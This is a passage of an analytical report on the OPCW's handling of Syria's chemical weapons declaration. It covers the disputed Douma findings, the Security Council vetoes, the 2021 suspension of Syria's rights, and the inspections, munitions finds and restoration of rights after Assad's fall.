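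Repeated use of one design over 18 months also suggests a workshop, a supply of parts and people who knew how to build it. The team obtained information that chlorine bombs were prepared at a site in Masyaf and taken to Hama air base, about 40 kilometres away. It also understood that Syria's high command had delegated the decision to use chlorine to field commanders, who sent their requests through air force intelligence. If that is correct, Syria had a standing chlorine programme, and inspectors would have been more likely to find it by looking for metal bomb parts and records than by measuring quantities of chlorine.

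The design also helps answer the claim that rebels staged the attack. The team argued that hoaxers would have copied a bomb the air force was already known to drop. They could hardly have guessed which new design the air force would adopt later.

Chemical tests on the cylinder supported the same conclusion. Rust at its neck contained seven times as much chloride as rust on its body, and a compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the paint was 21 times as concentrated at the neck. Chlorine escaping from the top would leave that pattern, whereas general contamination would tend to leave a more even one.

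Tracing the cylinder to Hama was harder. The flight records that the new Syrian government supplied for the base list no suitable helicopter that evening. Experts told the team that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records. That may be so, but a missing entry does not support the finding. The team also could not authenticate radio recordings said to be of the pilot. The team's case rests on the 22 witnesses who described a helicopter, the aircraft spotters who said it left from Hama, and the physical evidence that the cylinder fell from a height.

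### The dispute over Douma

The Douma finding has caused the OPCW more trouble than any other. The attack took place on 7 April 2018, as the government was about to retake the town. Inspectors from the Fact-Finding Mission reached Damascus a week later, but a scouting visit came under fire, and they did not reach the first site until 21 April. By then, Russian military police were escorting visitors. The American ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, suspected that Russia had tampered with the scene, which Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov denied.

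In July the mission reported that it had found chlorinated organic compounds but no nerve agent. It was still studying how two gas cylinders had ended up in two apartment buildings. In March 2019 it concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

Russia and Syria maintained that rescue workers and rebels had staged the scene. Soon after the attack, the two countries brought Douma residents to The Hague, where they told reporters that there had been no chemical attack. The Syrian government had just recaptured the town, which limits how far their statements can be relied on.

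The objections from inside the OPCW were more serious. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had studied the cylinders, wrote an assessment that became public in May 2019. He thought it more probable that somebody had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them, because the damage to the cylinders and the roofs did not seem to match a fall. Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, had protested in 2018 about the editing of its interim report. He argued that traces of chlorinated compounds could come from ordinary sources such as household bleach, and that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. Both men said that managers had disregarded contrary evidence.

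Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü as Director-General in July 2018, responded in February 2020 after an inquiry into the leaks. He said that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and that Whelan had left before the mission did most of its analysis. He said the mission had gathered more evidence and consulted outside experts in the following months, and he stood by its conclusions.

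The first half of that reply is poor. The man's minor role doesn't make him wrong about the hole in the roof, and the OPCW would have persuaded more people by answering his calculations one by one. The second half is stronger, because both men formed their views of the investigation before it was finished.

The Investigation and Identification Team re-examined the case and concluded in OPCW (2023) that at least one helicopter of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit, had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name. According to the team, one cylinder burst on a roof and quickly filled the building below with a very high concentration of chlorine. This partly explains why people died so fast. The team also examined whether the attack was staged and found no evidence that it was. Russia rejected the report.

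The team's version is more likely. Hoaxers would have had to supply 43 bodies as well as two cylinders, in a town under bombardment. Some doubt remains, partly because nobody can examine the cylinders again. They stayed in Syria, whose government reported in 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them, so the team could never run the tests it later ran on the cylinder from Kafr Zeita. The team's argument about the novel design does not apply to these cylinders either, because by April 2018 a hoaxer could have copied the design.

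Very little about Syria's declaration depends on whether the team is right about Douma. Without Douma, the list still contains nine government attacks, including all three with sarin. If the team is right, the attack still used an industrial gas that Syria could have bought the month before.

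## Responding to a declaration known to be false

The sarin attacks of 2017 convinced most governments that Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons. In June 2018 the Conference of the States Parties concluded, in the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), that Syria's attacks showed "by direct implication" that it had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. The Conference based this partly on three chlorine attacks, which are poor evidence for that conclusion, but the sarin attack at Khan Sheikhoun was enough to support it.

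By then the Secretariat had spent four years on the mildest responses, consulting Syria and reporting publicly on the gaps. No country could veto either. The consultations led Syria to amend its declaration but did not reveal a large hidden stock, while the reports gave governments evidence to justify stronger action.

### The Security Council's threat of sanctions

The Security Council warned of Chapter VII measures in resolution 2118, but to impose them it had to pass a second resolution, which needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

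Western governments proposed a Security Council sanctions resolution on 28 February 2017, after the Joint Investigative Mechanism had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks. The draft would have sanctioned 21 Syrian individuals, companies and organisations, according to the United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution*. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council vetoes undermine accountability for chemical weapons use in Syria* also lists an embargo on arms and on chemicals intended as weapons, with a panel of experts to monitor it. The draft would also have banned the supply of helicopters, which the air force used to drop chlorine.

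The draft got the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China vetoed it. China Daily's *Security Council fails to adopt resolution on Syria sanctions over chemical weapons* (2017) reported that Russia's deputy ambassador, Vladimir Safronkov, said it would undermine the peace talks in Geneva and that the helicopter ban would hamper counter-terrorism. The helicopter objection had some force, since Syria was also fighting the Islamic State. But it was a reason to drop only that ban, and hardly a reason to spare people involved in making chemical weapons from sanctions. Twenty-four days after the vote, a Syrian jet dropped sarin near Ltamenah.

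Governments could still impose their own sanctions. In April 2017 the United States blacklisted 271 employees of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, and in July the European Union listed 16 Syrian officers and scientists. In January 2018 France launched a partnership of states that promised to increase pressure on those responsible for chemical attacks. It had 38 members by that December, according to the U.S. State Department (2019). Asset freezes and travel bans probably meant little to most employees of a Syrian weapons laboratory, and Syria was already under much wider sanctions because of the war. There is no sign that these measures led to a fuller declaration.

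### The end of the Joint Investigative Mechanism

Russia had supported the creation of the Mechanism in 2015. In the autumn of 2017 it blocked every attempt to keep it going.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Sanctions over chemical weapons | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 October 2017 | Renewal of the Mechanism | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November 2017 | Renewal for one year (American draft) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
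| 17 November 2017 | Extension by 30 days (Japanese draft) | 12 | 2 | 1 |

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* and *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* give the vote counts for October and 17 November. China abstained in all three votes on the Mechanism, so Russia's veto alone ended it. UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* reports that the vote of 16 November was the tenth time Russia had blocked Council action on Syria. A rival draft that Russia favoured failed the same day.

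Russia rejected the Mechanism's findings and wanted substantial reforms before it would agree to further investigations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Some criticism of the Mechanism was fair, since the Mechanism itself had doubts about the aircraft at Khan Sheikhoun. But if Russia had wanted a better investigation, it could have accepted Japan's proposed 30-day extension and used the time to negotiate. By vetoing even that, Russia showed that it preferred no investigation to the existing one.

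### The June 2018 decision on attribution

For the next seven months, no international body had a mandate to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Üzümcü called this a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

Eleven governments, including Britain, France and the United States, asked for a special session of the Conference, where no country has a veto. Britain's draft gave the Secretariat the Mechanism's old task in Syria. It also let the Director-General help any member identify those behind an attack on its territory, if that member asked.

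Opponents proposed five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. The Conference then adopted Britain's draft on 27 June by 82 votes to 24. It needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a review of the year for SIPRI, gives the number of abstentions as 26. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists India, South Africa and the Philippines among those against, so the opposition extended beyond Assad's allies.

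The opponents then tried to stop the OPCW from paying for the work. In October 2018 a budget that included it failed in the Executive Council with 27 votes in favor, one short of the required 28. Five members voted against it and eight abstained. The following month the Conference passed the budget by 99 votes to 27 and rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a working group to review how the Secretariat would carry out the June decision.

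The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team as a result, and by January 2026 the team had published five reports on seven incidents. The team's first report gave the Council grounds to confront Syria directly about its declaration.

### Three measures in 90 days

That April 2020 report held the Syrian air force responsible for the three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Arms Control Law, 2020) noted that the Secretariat had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

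On 9 July 2020 the Council adopted a decision that France had submitted on behalf of 40 delegations. It gave Syria 90 days to complete three measures:

- declare the facilities where it had developed, produced, stockpiled and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin, sarin precursors and any chlorine held for prohibited purposes, along with its production and related facilities;
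- resolve all the outstanding issues in its initial declaration.

The Executive Council adopted the decision by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020). China, Iran and Russia voted against. If two of the 29 had abstained, the decision would have failed. The decision also ordered inspections of air bases, but in May 2026 the Secretariat was still waiting for conditions safe enough to carry them out.

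On 20 July, Director-General Fernando Arias wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister, Faisal Mekdad, to explain what Syria had to do and offer help. Mekdad had not replied by 14 October, when Arias reported in the OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020) that Syria had completed none of the measures.

Syria could not realistically have completed the third measure in 90 days. It had been arguing with the inspectors over the outstanding issues for six years, and some of them needed site visits and laboratory work that could take months. Even the government that replaced Assad's, which let inspectors in and gave them documents, had not completed any of the three measures by May 2026. But Assad's government could have named a depot within the 90 days, or at least answered the letter. Its failure to do either is better evidence that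 it was unwilling to comply than its failure to finish on time.

### The suspension of April 2021

The Convention lets the Conference suspend a member's rights if the member ignores a Council request to correct a problem. France and 45 other delegations proposed this for Syria. The Conference agreed on 21 April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021).

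Syria lost its vote in both the Conference and the Council. It could no longer seek a Council seat, and its representatives could not hold office in either body or in the organs under them. Under the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria would regain these rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures. Syria remained a party to the Convention, as the Syrian Network for Human Rights points out, and was still bound by all its obligations.

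Joanna Roper, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, called the suspension "a measured response", according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. The Algemeiner's *Syria Loses Chemical Weapons Watchdog Voting Rights After Poison Gas Findings* (2021) described it as "largely symbolic", which is closer to the truth. Syria had attended the Council's July 2020 meeting only as an observer, so it had no vote there. In the Conference, it had cast only one of the 15 votes against its suspension. Syria could still speak, and a year later it was using OPCW meetings to attack the Fact-Finding Mission.

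The condition for regaining these rights was also badly designed. Even if Syria had declared ten hidden depots, it would have recovered none of the rights until it had settled every outstanding issue. In November 2025 the Conference let the Council take partial progress into account. The Council restored the rights to Assad's successors on 9 July 2026, as Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

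The Conference took one further step while Assad was in power, recommending in November 2023 that members stop transferring certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. This was closer to a sanction, but each government decided for itself whether to follow it.

### Whether the OPCW had the right to do this

Two days after the June 2018 vote, the Russian Foreign Ministry set out its legal case in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018). It argued that the Convention gives no OPCW body a mandate to attribute responsibility, so members would have to amend the treaty first. It also argued that only the Security Council can take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is a major part of that power. Finally, it objected that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the findings of the Mechanism, which the OPCW had not created.

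The supporters relied on Article VIII, which lets the Conference take decisions on any matter within the Convention's scope and requires it to review compliance. They also cited a rule on investigations of alleged use, under which inspectors must report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The June decision closely follows that wording and requires the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting information "potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

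Russia has a point that tracing a chemical's origin is different from naming the squadron that dropped it, and the treaty never explicitly gives the Secretariat the second task. But a body that has to review compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons can hardly do so without asking who used them. The argument about coercion is much weaker, because the team has no coercive powers and the Security Council kept all of its own. The Conference did not need to supervise the Mechanism to rely on its published findings.

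Syria gave eight reasons for voting against the June decision. McLeish quotes its claims that the decision was "politicized", went beyond the Convention and was "based on deceit". In 2021 its delegate, Rania Alrifaiy, urged members to reject what she called fabricated allegations. Syria's delegation to the OPCW (2022) complained that the Fact-Finding Mission rushed to investigate allegations against the government but delayed when Syria asked it to investigate attacks by "terrorists". The mission had apparently still not reported on some of Syria's requests from 2017 and 2018, so the complaint about delay may be justified. But the delay doesn't show that investigators protected the government's enemies, since the Mechanism and the team blamed the Islamic State for three mustard attacks.

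The suspension has a firmer legal basis than attribution. Article XII explicitly provides for it, and the Council and Conference followed the required procedure. The Council made a request with a deadline, Syria failed to comply, and the Conference voted on the Council's recommendation. The European Union (2020) said that the Council's request had been "carefully drafted in accordance with the Convention". A government that rejected all the Investigation and Identification Team's findings could still have supported the suspension, because Syria had also failed to resolve the outstanding issues in its declaration.

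### The air strikes of 2017 and 2018

The United States attacked Shayrat air base on 7 April 2017, three days after the sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun. President Donald Trump said he wanted to prevent and deter the spread and use of chemical weapons. On 14 April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed the research centre at Barzah and two sites at Him Shinshar, near Homs, one a suspected weapons store and the other a bunker. The three governments wanted to damage Syria's chemical programme as well as deter further attacks. Theresa May, the British prime minister, said the aim was not regime change.

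The strikes may have worked better against sarin than against chlorine. Neither the Mechanism nor the team has attributed any sarin attack after the first strike to the Syrian government, although the air force had used sarin three times in the two weeks before it. Chlorine attacks continued, at Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma that April. The official list of government attacks includes none after the second strike.

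But that list is incomplete, and in late 2025 the Secretariat was still seeking information about an alleged attack at Tallet al-Kbayneh in May 2019. The government also had less reason to use chemical weapons after April 2018, because it took Douma and then several other opposition areas within a few months. The strikes probably discouraged the use of sarin, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the decline in chlorine attacks.

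The military strikes on Syria did nothing to improve its declaration. The United States and its allies punished Syria for using chemical weapons but never threatened to bomb it for hiding them. Assad could therefore avoid another strike by not using his remaining sarin, even if he never declared it to inspectors.

The legal objection to the strikes is stronger than the objection to attribution. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the three governments had neither. Britain argued that international law also permits limited force to relieve extreme humanitarian suffering when there is no practical alternative. Many states reject that exception. Britain's argument would also have been hard to apply to a government that had made a false declaration but had stopped using the weapons.

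### Why Assad's government did not confess

Exposure did sometimes make Syria more truthful, but its amendments cost little because it gave up hardly any weapons and faced no new penalty.

Syria had far more to lose by meeting the demands of July 2020. If it had named the depot that held the sarin bombs used in Ltamenah, it would have admitted to the attacks. The June 2018 decision required the Secretariat to share information with a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions, and nobody offered leniency in return for a confession. Assad would also have lost whatever weapons he still had and contradicted years of denials that Russia had defended.

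A simple comparison shows why the threat of exposure wasn't enough:

Cost of silence = cost of suspension + (chance of proof × penalty after proof)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that confession would do the government 50 units of harm and suspension does it 1. Russia can block most penalties, so proof of hidden weapons would add only 10. Even if inspectors are certain to find proof, silence does 11 units of harm, which is less than confession would, so the government stays silent. Without Russia's protection, the penalty might be 100, and silence would become the worse choice once the chance of proof rose above 49 per cent. Better inspections raise the chance of proof, but they cannot change the government's decision while the penalty is only 10.

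Russia also protected Syria outside the Security Council. It opposed the OPCW's budget for identifying who carried out chemical attacks and, according to the Dutch government, sent military intelligence officers to The Hague in April 2018 to hack the organisation's networks. Dutch intelligence stopped the operation and escorted the officers out of the country. But Russia could not block decisions in the Conference, and it lost every major vote there on Syria. The Conference could take away Syria's vote, but little else that mattered to Assad.

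In 2013, Assad had reason to declare his stockpile, because Russia wanted him to accept the deal and he might have lost part of his air force if he had declared nothing. He could also declare the stockpile without admitting that his forces had used any of it at Ghouta.

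## Reopening the file after Assad's fall, 2024 to 2026

Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. The rebels who replaced it had far less to lose by telling the truth, because they could reveal a hidden depot and blame Assad for it. Western countries also gave them an incentive by making full cooperation with the OPCW a condition for lifting sanctions and giving economic aid, according to *Syria's Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat*, an analysis by the Israeli research centre Alma. But the new rulers had not run the chemical programme, so they would often have to find out what Syria owned before they could declare it.

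### Air strikes and promises

Israel bombed several sites after Assad's fall. According to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Israeli foreign minister Gideon Saar said the targets included "residual chemical weapons capabilities" that Israel wanted to keep away from radicals. The fear was reasonable because Syria's army had just collapsed.

But a strike on a chemical weapons store also destroys evidence. If a missile collapses a hangar holding 50 chemical bombs, inspectors may never learn how many were there, or whether there were any. Mohamad Katoub, whom the new government made its ambassador to the OPCW, later cited the Israeli strikes as one reason the search had been so complicated.

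Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the offensive against Assad, promised to protect chemical weapons sites and never to use such weapons. In *OPCW 66th Meeting of the Executive Council*, David True, Britain's deputy representative to the OPCW, noted the promise and added that resolution 2118 bound all parties in Syria. The Secretariat held that Syria's legal obligations stayed in force whoever governed it. The new government therefore inherited Assad's declaration, the duty to correct it and the 2013 order to let inspectors into any site in the country.

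In February 2025 OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias met in Damascus with Ahmad al-Sharaa, the rebel leader who had become acting president. The OPCW called the talks "long, productive and very open", according to al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025). Inspectors began visiting sites the following month. In June the Secretariat moved the work from the Declaration Assessment Team to a new Office of Special Missions. By January 2026 the OPCW again had a continuous presence in Syria, a UN official told the Security Council, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

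### More than a hundred suspected locations

Syria had declared 26 locations, but the Secretariat had information that more than 100 others "may have been involved in activities related to chemical weapons". These are leads, and some will turn out to be wrong.

By late November 2025 inspectors had visited 19 sites, only four of which Assad's government had declared, according to Alma. The OPCW reported on 24 May 2026 that inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and held several rounds of interviews with former chemical weapons experts. It judged that at least four of these locations could be "declarable", meaning that Syria may have had to include them in its declaration. Inspectors still had to establish exactly what had happened there.

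If the inspectors had picked their sites at random, four real ones out of twenty-odd would suggest around 20 among 100, though with so few visits the true number could plausibly be anything from 6 to 44. But they presumably went first to the places they knew most about, so the rest of the list probably contains a smaller share of real sites.

If ten of the sites on the list are real, ten random inspections would have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming that a visit to a real site always detects it. If the state has time to clear its sites, so that a visit to a real one succeeds only one time in ten, the chance drops to about 10 per cent. The list would therefore have been much less useful while Assad was in power, even if inspectors had held every name on it in 2014. The new government made it more likely that a visit to a real site would find something.

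The work was still slow. The OPCW visited more than 20 locations in 14 months, and at that pace the whole list would take nearly six years. This was partly because of the security situation. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and by 10 March further visits were on hold, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The OPCW's staff left Syria on 17 March and resumed site visits at the beginning of May.

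That September, Ibrahim Olabi, Syria's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that repeated Israeli attacks had impeded the work, at times stopping it completely and forcing visits to be cancelled. The OPCW confirms that the work was interrupted in the spring but attributes this to "credible threats against several locations" and the worsening situation in the region, without naming a country.

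Syria also lacked equipment and trained people, which limited what its willingness to declare everything could achieve. In November 2025 the Secretariat sent Council members an assessment of what the country needed, including the means to reach sites safely, protect teams, and store, move and destroy chemicals. Syrian personnel also needed training in how to avoid accidents and breaks in the chain of custody. Six months later the Secretariat was still waiting for Syria's written comments on the assessment.

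### Buried barrels and missing cylinders

In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in the samples, along with a substance that forms when the agent breaks down. The inspectors went back on 11 January 2026 for four more samples, and these contained a second agent. The public report does not name either agent, give the location or estimate how much is in the barrels.

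These barrels contained agent, whereas most of what inspectors found later was empty. The Convention exempts weapons buried before 1977, so inspectors need to know when the barrels were buried as well as what is in them.

Later that January a team went to a location near Aleppo to assess "storage containers for chemical precursors and 75 undeclared cylinders", in the words of the Secretariat's report as Rev gives them. The team saw more than a dozen large containers when it arrived. The 75 cylinders had disappeared. (They are not the 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride that an American plant disposed of in 2016, since Syria had declared those.)

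Syria's army command opened an investigation and sent the OPCW its preliminary findings, but had not finished by late May. Public accounts do not describe what the cylinders held. Thieves may have taken empty cylinders for scrap metal, which would destroy evidence but pose little danger. If the cylinders were full, someone in Syria may have 75 containers of a toxic chemical.

The disappearance is also awkward for the new government because it happened after the Secretariat had learned of the cylinders and while the government was responsible for the site. On 10 December 2025, seven weeks before the visit, the Secretariat had reminded Syria in writing to preserve the integrity of declared and suspected sites. In 2013 inspectors could seal a declared depot soon after Syria named it, but preserving evidence at an uninspected suspected site depends on whoever guards it.

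### The documents

The new authorities also began to supply documents missing from the programme's records. On 15 January 2026 they handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in Damascus. Three more boxes, containing over 7,500 pages, followed on 4 March. The Secretariat scanned the contents of those three boxes and returned the originals.

Syrian officials have since given higher totals. In June, Olabi spoke of more than 60,000 pages, according to Flatoff. In October, the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, claimed "more than 100,000 official documents", in ABC Color's *Siria y la OPAQ trabajan en una hoja de ruta para cerrar* (2026). In November, the emergency minister, Raed al-Saleh, claimed more than 100,000 pages, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The correct unit is more likely pages, because that fits the June figure,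 while 100,000 separate documents would probably run to several times as many pages.

The number of pages is a poor measure of the documents' value, as the 1,000 unexplained pages from Assad's government had shown in 2024. One production log from the plant that Syria claimed never to have used might resolve more questions than a box of personnel files. The Secretariat had promised to report its analysis to the Council "in due course".

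### The finds of May 2026

In early May a team went to several high-priority undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas of Syria, and it was still there when the OPCW issued its report of 24 May. By then it had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands more pages of documents. Separately from the munitions, it had also found chemicals and related equipment, and these were still being analysed.

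The May report names no model of bomb or rocket and mentions no attack in connection with the finds. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* credits it with matching the bombs to those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Sheikhoun in 2017, but that detail must have come from elsewhere. On 4 June Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. In September, according to an automatic UN transcript, the American representative identified the munitions awaiting destruction as empty M4000 bombs, similar to those used at Khan Sheikhoun, and Volcano rockets, similar to those used at Ghouta.

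The M4000 is also the probable source of the bomb fragment from Ltamenah. Assad's government falsely claimed that none of its 2,000 chemical bombs were left, when at least 42 had survived. If the 42 came from that stock, they make up only about 2 per cent of it, and Syria's account of what happened to the other 98 per cent may well be true.

Rockets of the type used at Ghouta have now turned up among the remnants of the Assad government's chemical weapons programme. This doesn't prove who fired the ones at Ghouta, since rebels could have captured some, but it makes the government's claim that rebels carried out the attack harder to defend.

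Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and asked for a "depoliticised" examination, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). He also said that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

The inspectors found the weapons 17 months after Assad fled, in territory his enemies controlled and with their help, so somebody could have moved things in the meantime. Faking the finds would have been difficult, however, because the new government would have had to obtain dozens of specialised munitions. The obvious source is the old government's chemical programme, in which case the weapons were still undeclared and only their location would be false. Russia itself praised Syria's cooperation three months after the discovery.

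### From discovery to destruction

When a chemical weapon is found, Syria must first add it to its declaration. Before destruction can begin, Syria and the OPCW must then agree on how inspectors will work at the storage site, in a facility agreement, and the Executive Council must approve a plan for verifying the destruction.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| May | Inspectors find the munitions, chemicals and equipment |
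| June | Syria amends its declaration |
| July | The Council approves agreements for two stores and a plan for verifying destruction |
| August | Inspectors check the stock at one store and verify the destruction of 42 bombs |

In the June amendments, Syria declared one more production facility, a recently found chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty chemical munitions. It also declared two storage facilities, at al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and at Homs, where it was keeping what the inspectors had found. The amendments brought the number of declared production facilities to 28. The OPCW had verified the destruction of the other 27 and had reported this for eight years.

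In August a team inspected one of the two stores. Nakamitsu told the Security Council that the inventories matched Syria's recent declarations and that the team had verified the "irreversible destruction" of 42 aerial bombs. The match is good evidence that Syria described that store's contents accurately, but it was almost certain because inspectors had seen the weapons before Syria put them there. The match doesn't help show whether there are more bombs elsewhere.

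The weapons were destroyed about three months after they were discovered, whereas under Assad a question about one sample could go unanswered for six years. Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss diplomat who succeeded Arias that summer, called this the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). She dated it from 2014 because the last chemicals from Assad's original declaration, destroyed in 2016, were destroyed abroad.

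The fate of the rest is less clear. AP (2026) reported in July that the plan for al-Qutayfah included materials used to make a nerve agent. Nakamitsu described it as a plan for Category 3 weapons, which would exclude chemicals. Her description is more specific and fits what inspectors did in August. If she is right, the nerve-agent ingredient, which is the more dangerous item, would need a separate plan.

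On 23 November al-Saleh told the Conference of the States Parties that Syria had destroyed a first "chemical missile" under OPCW verification, and called this a historic turning point (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Accounts of Dallafior's speech the next day mention only the 42 bombs. The missile may have been one of the rockets found in May, or al-Saleh may have used the word loosely for a bomb.

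Dallafior announced one new find, equipment that a team had identified in early November and believed was for producing or using chemical weapons. She dated the programme her staff were dealing with from July 2000 to December 2024, the period of Bashar al-Assad's presidency. The programme began earlier, and Syria's duty to declare production plants covers the period since 1946.

### Destroying weapons where they lie

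Some munitions are too corroded or damaged to transport. On 8 October 2025 the Executive Council agreed that, in exceptional cases, Syria could destroy remnants of chemical weapons where they are found, under an expedited procedure. The 42 bombs do not seem to have needed this procedure, since they went through the standard steps at an approved destruction facility.

As of May 2026, the Secretariat and Syria were still working out how the expedited procedure would operate. It has to allow for verification, protect workers and the environment, and preserve evidence of chemical attacks. Preserving evidence conflicts with the other requirements because the safest thing to do with a leaking sarin bomb is to destroy it at once, but a prosecutor would want to know its markings, the impurities in its sarin and who had signed for it. Photographs, samples and a few preserved parts can provide much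 of this evidence if somebody collects them before destruction begins.

### The return of Syria's rights

Under the suspension of April 2021, Syria could recover its voting rights only by completing all three measures the Council had demanded in 2020. On 24 May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria "had not completed any of these measures", but the Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July.

The Council could do so because the Conference had changed the rule on 28 November 2025, handing it the decision and allowing it to take "any progress made" into account. The Conference added that the change responded to Syria's particular circumstances and set no precedent. Declaring current stocks was one of the three measures, so the June amendments gave the Council some progress to cite, although nobody could yet show that Syria had declared all its stocks.

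Arias said the decisions reflected "tangible progress" and constructive engagement, according to AP. Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026) gives the other official reason in its headline. The Council acted by consensus, so the United States and Russia agreed on a question about Syria's chemical weapons, which they had rarely done since 2013. Politics outside the OPCW had shifted too, with Washington announcing a day earlier that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

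There was a case for waiting to lift the penalty. The OPCW insists that Syria's obligations belong to the state and survive a change of government, so ending the penalty for breaching them because the government had changed was a little awkward. The army had lost track of 75 cylinders that January, and inspectors had seen only a minority of the suspected sites. A future violator could also argue, despite what the Conference wrote about precedent, that the OPCW is not serious about its conditions.

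The case for restoring Syria's vote was stronger. The Conference had suspended Syria to pressure a government that refused to cooperate, and that government no longer existed. The third condition, settling every outstanding issue, may be impossible for anyone to meet, so under a strict reading Syria could have stayed suspended indefinitely, and Assad's successors would have been punished for information that he had destroyed or taken with him. The OPCW also gave up very little by returning one vote in the Conference, because Syria still had to declare and destroy everything it found and inspectors kept their right to enter any site.

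That right matters far more than the vote. In November 2026 Syria's delegation asked for a joint roadmap and timetable for completing inspections and destruction, aiming to end the "exceptional measures" against Syria, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. If those measures include the 2013 decision, ending them before inspectors have worked through the list would leave challenge inspections as the main legal route into an undeclared site. The present government might well let inspectors in without any order, but a later one might not.

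### Arrests and the coming trials

In May 2026 Katoub told Reuters that Syria had detained 18 people on suspicion of involvement in Assad's chemical weapons programme, according to al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026). He did not name them. In September Olabi said that Syria was preparing the first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons. In October al-Shaibani said that the 18, who included officers, would appear in court soon.

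News of the arrests comes from Syrian officials, and the OPCW's May report does not mention them. The arrests could help the inspectors a great deal, since under Assad the Declaration Assessment Team had little access to the people who had run the programme, some of whom may now be in custody in Damascus.

But a suspect awaiting trial may refuse to describe a plant because doing so would incriminate him, or he may tell his captors whatever he thinks they want to hear. A court could offer a lighter sentence for information that leads to a hidden store. That would help to complete the declaration, but many victims would understandably hate it. Katoub has argued that accountability is a safeguard against further attacks, and that peace in Syria will stay fragile without it.

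The new government's position also has a built-in bias. Olabi described the file as one "in which we are the victims, not the perpetrators", which is true of most of the chemical attacks on record. But Assad's government had also asked the OPCW to investigate alleged attacks by opposition groups, and some of the people who fought in such groups now govern the country. Their cooperation has been impressive where the evidence incriminates Assad, but it would be harder to sustain if a document or a sample incriminated one of their own.

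### Nineteen issues and a doubtful envoy

Nineteen of the 26 outstanding issues were still open in May 2026, the same number as in December 2024. Nakamitsu gave no new figure in September but said the remaining issues were still a serious concern because they could involve large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. France told the Security Council in June that the world was "only just beginning" to learn the extent of the hidden programme, according to Flatoff.

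Seventeen months with a cooperative government had therefore not closed a single issue. Obstruction caused some of the delay under Assad, but it cannot have been the only cause, or more issues would have been settled once it stopped. The finds do not resolve the largest issues either, because forty-two empty bombs cannot account for several hundred tonnes of missing agents and precursors, and the quantity in the buried barrels is still unknown.

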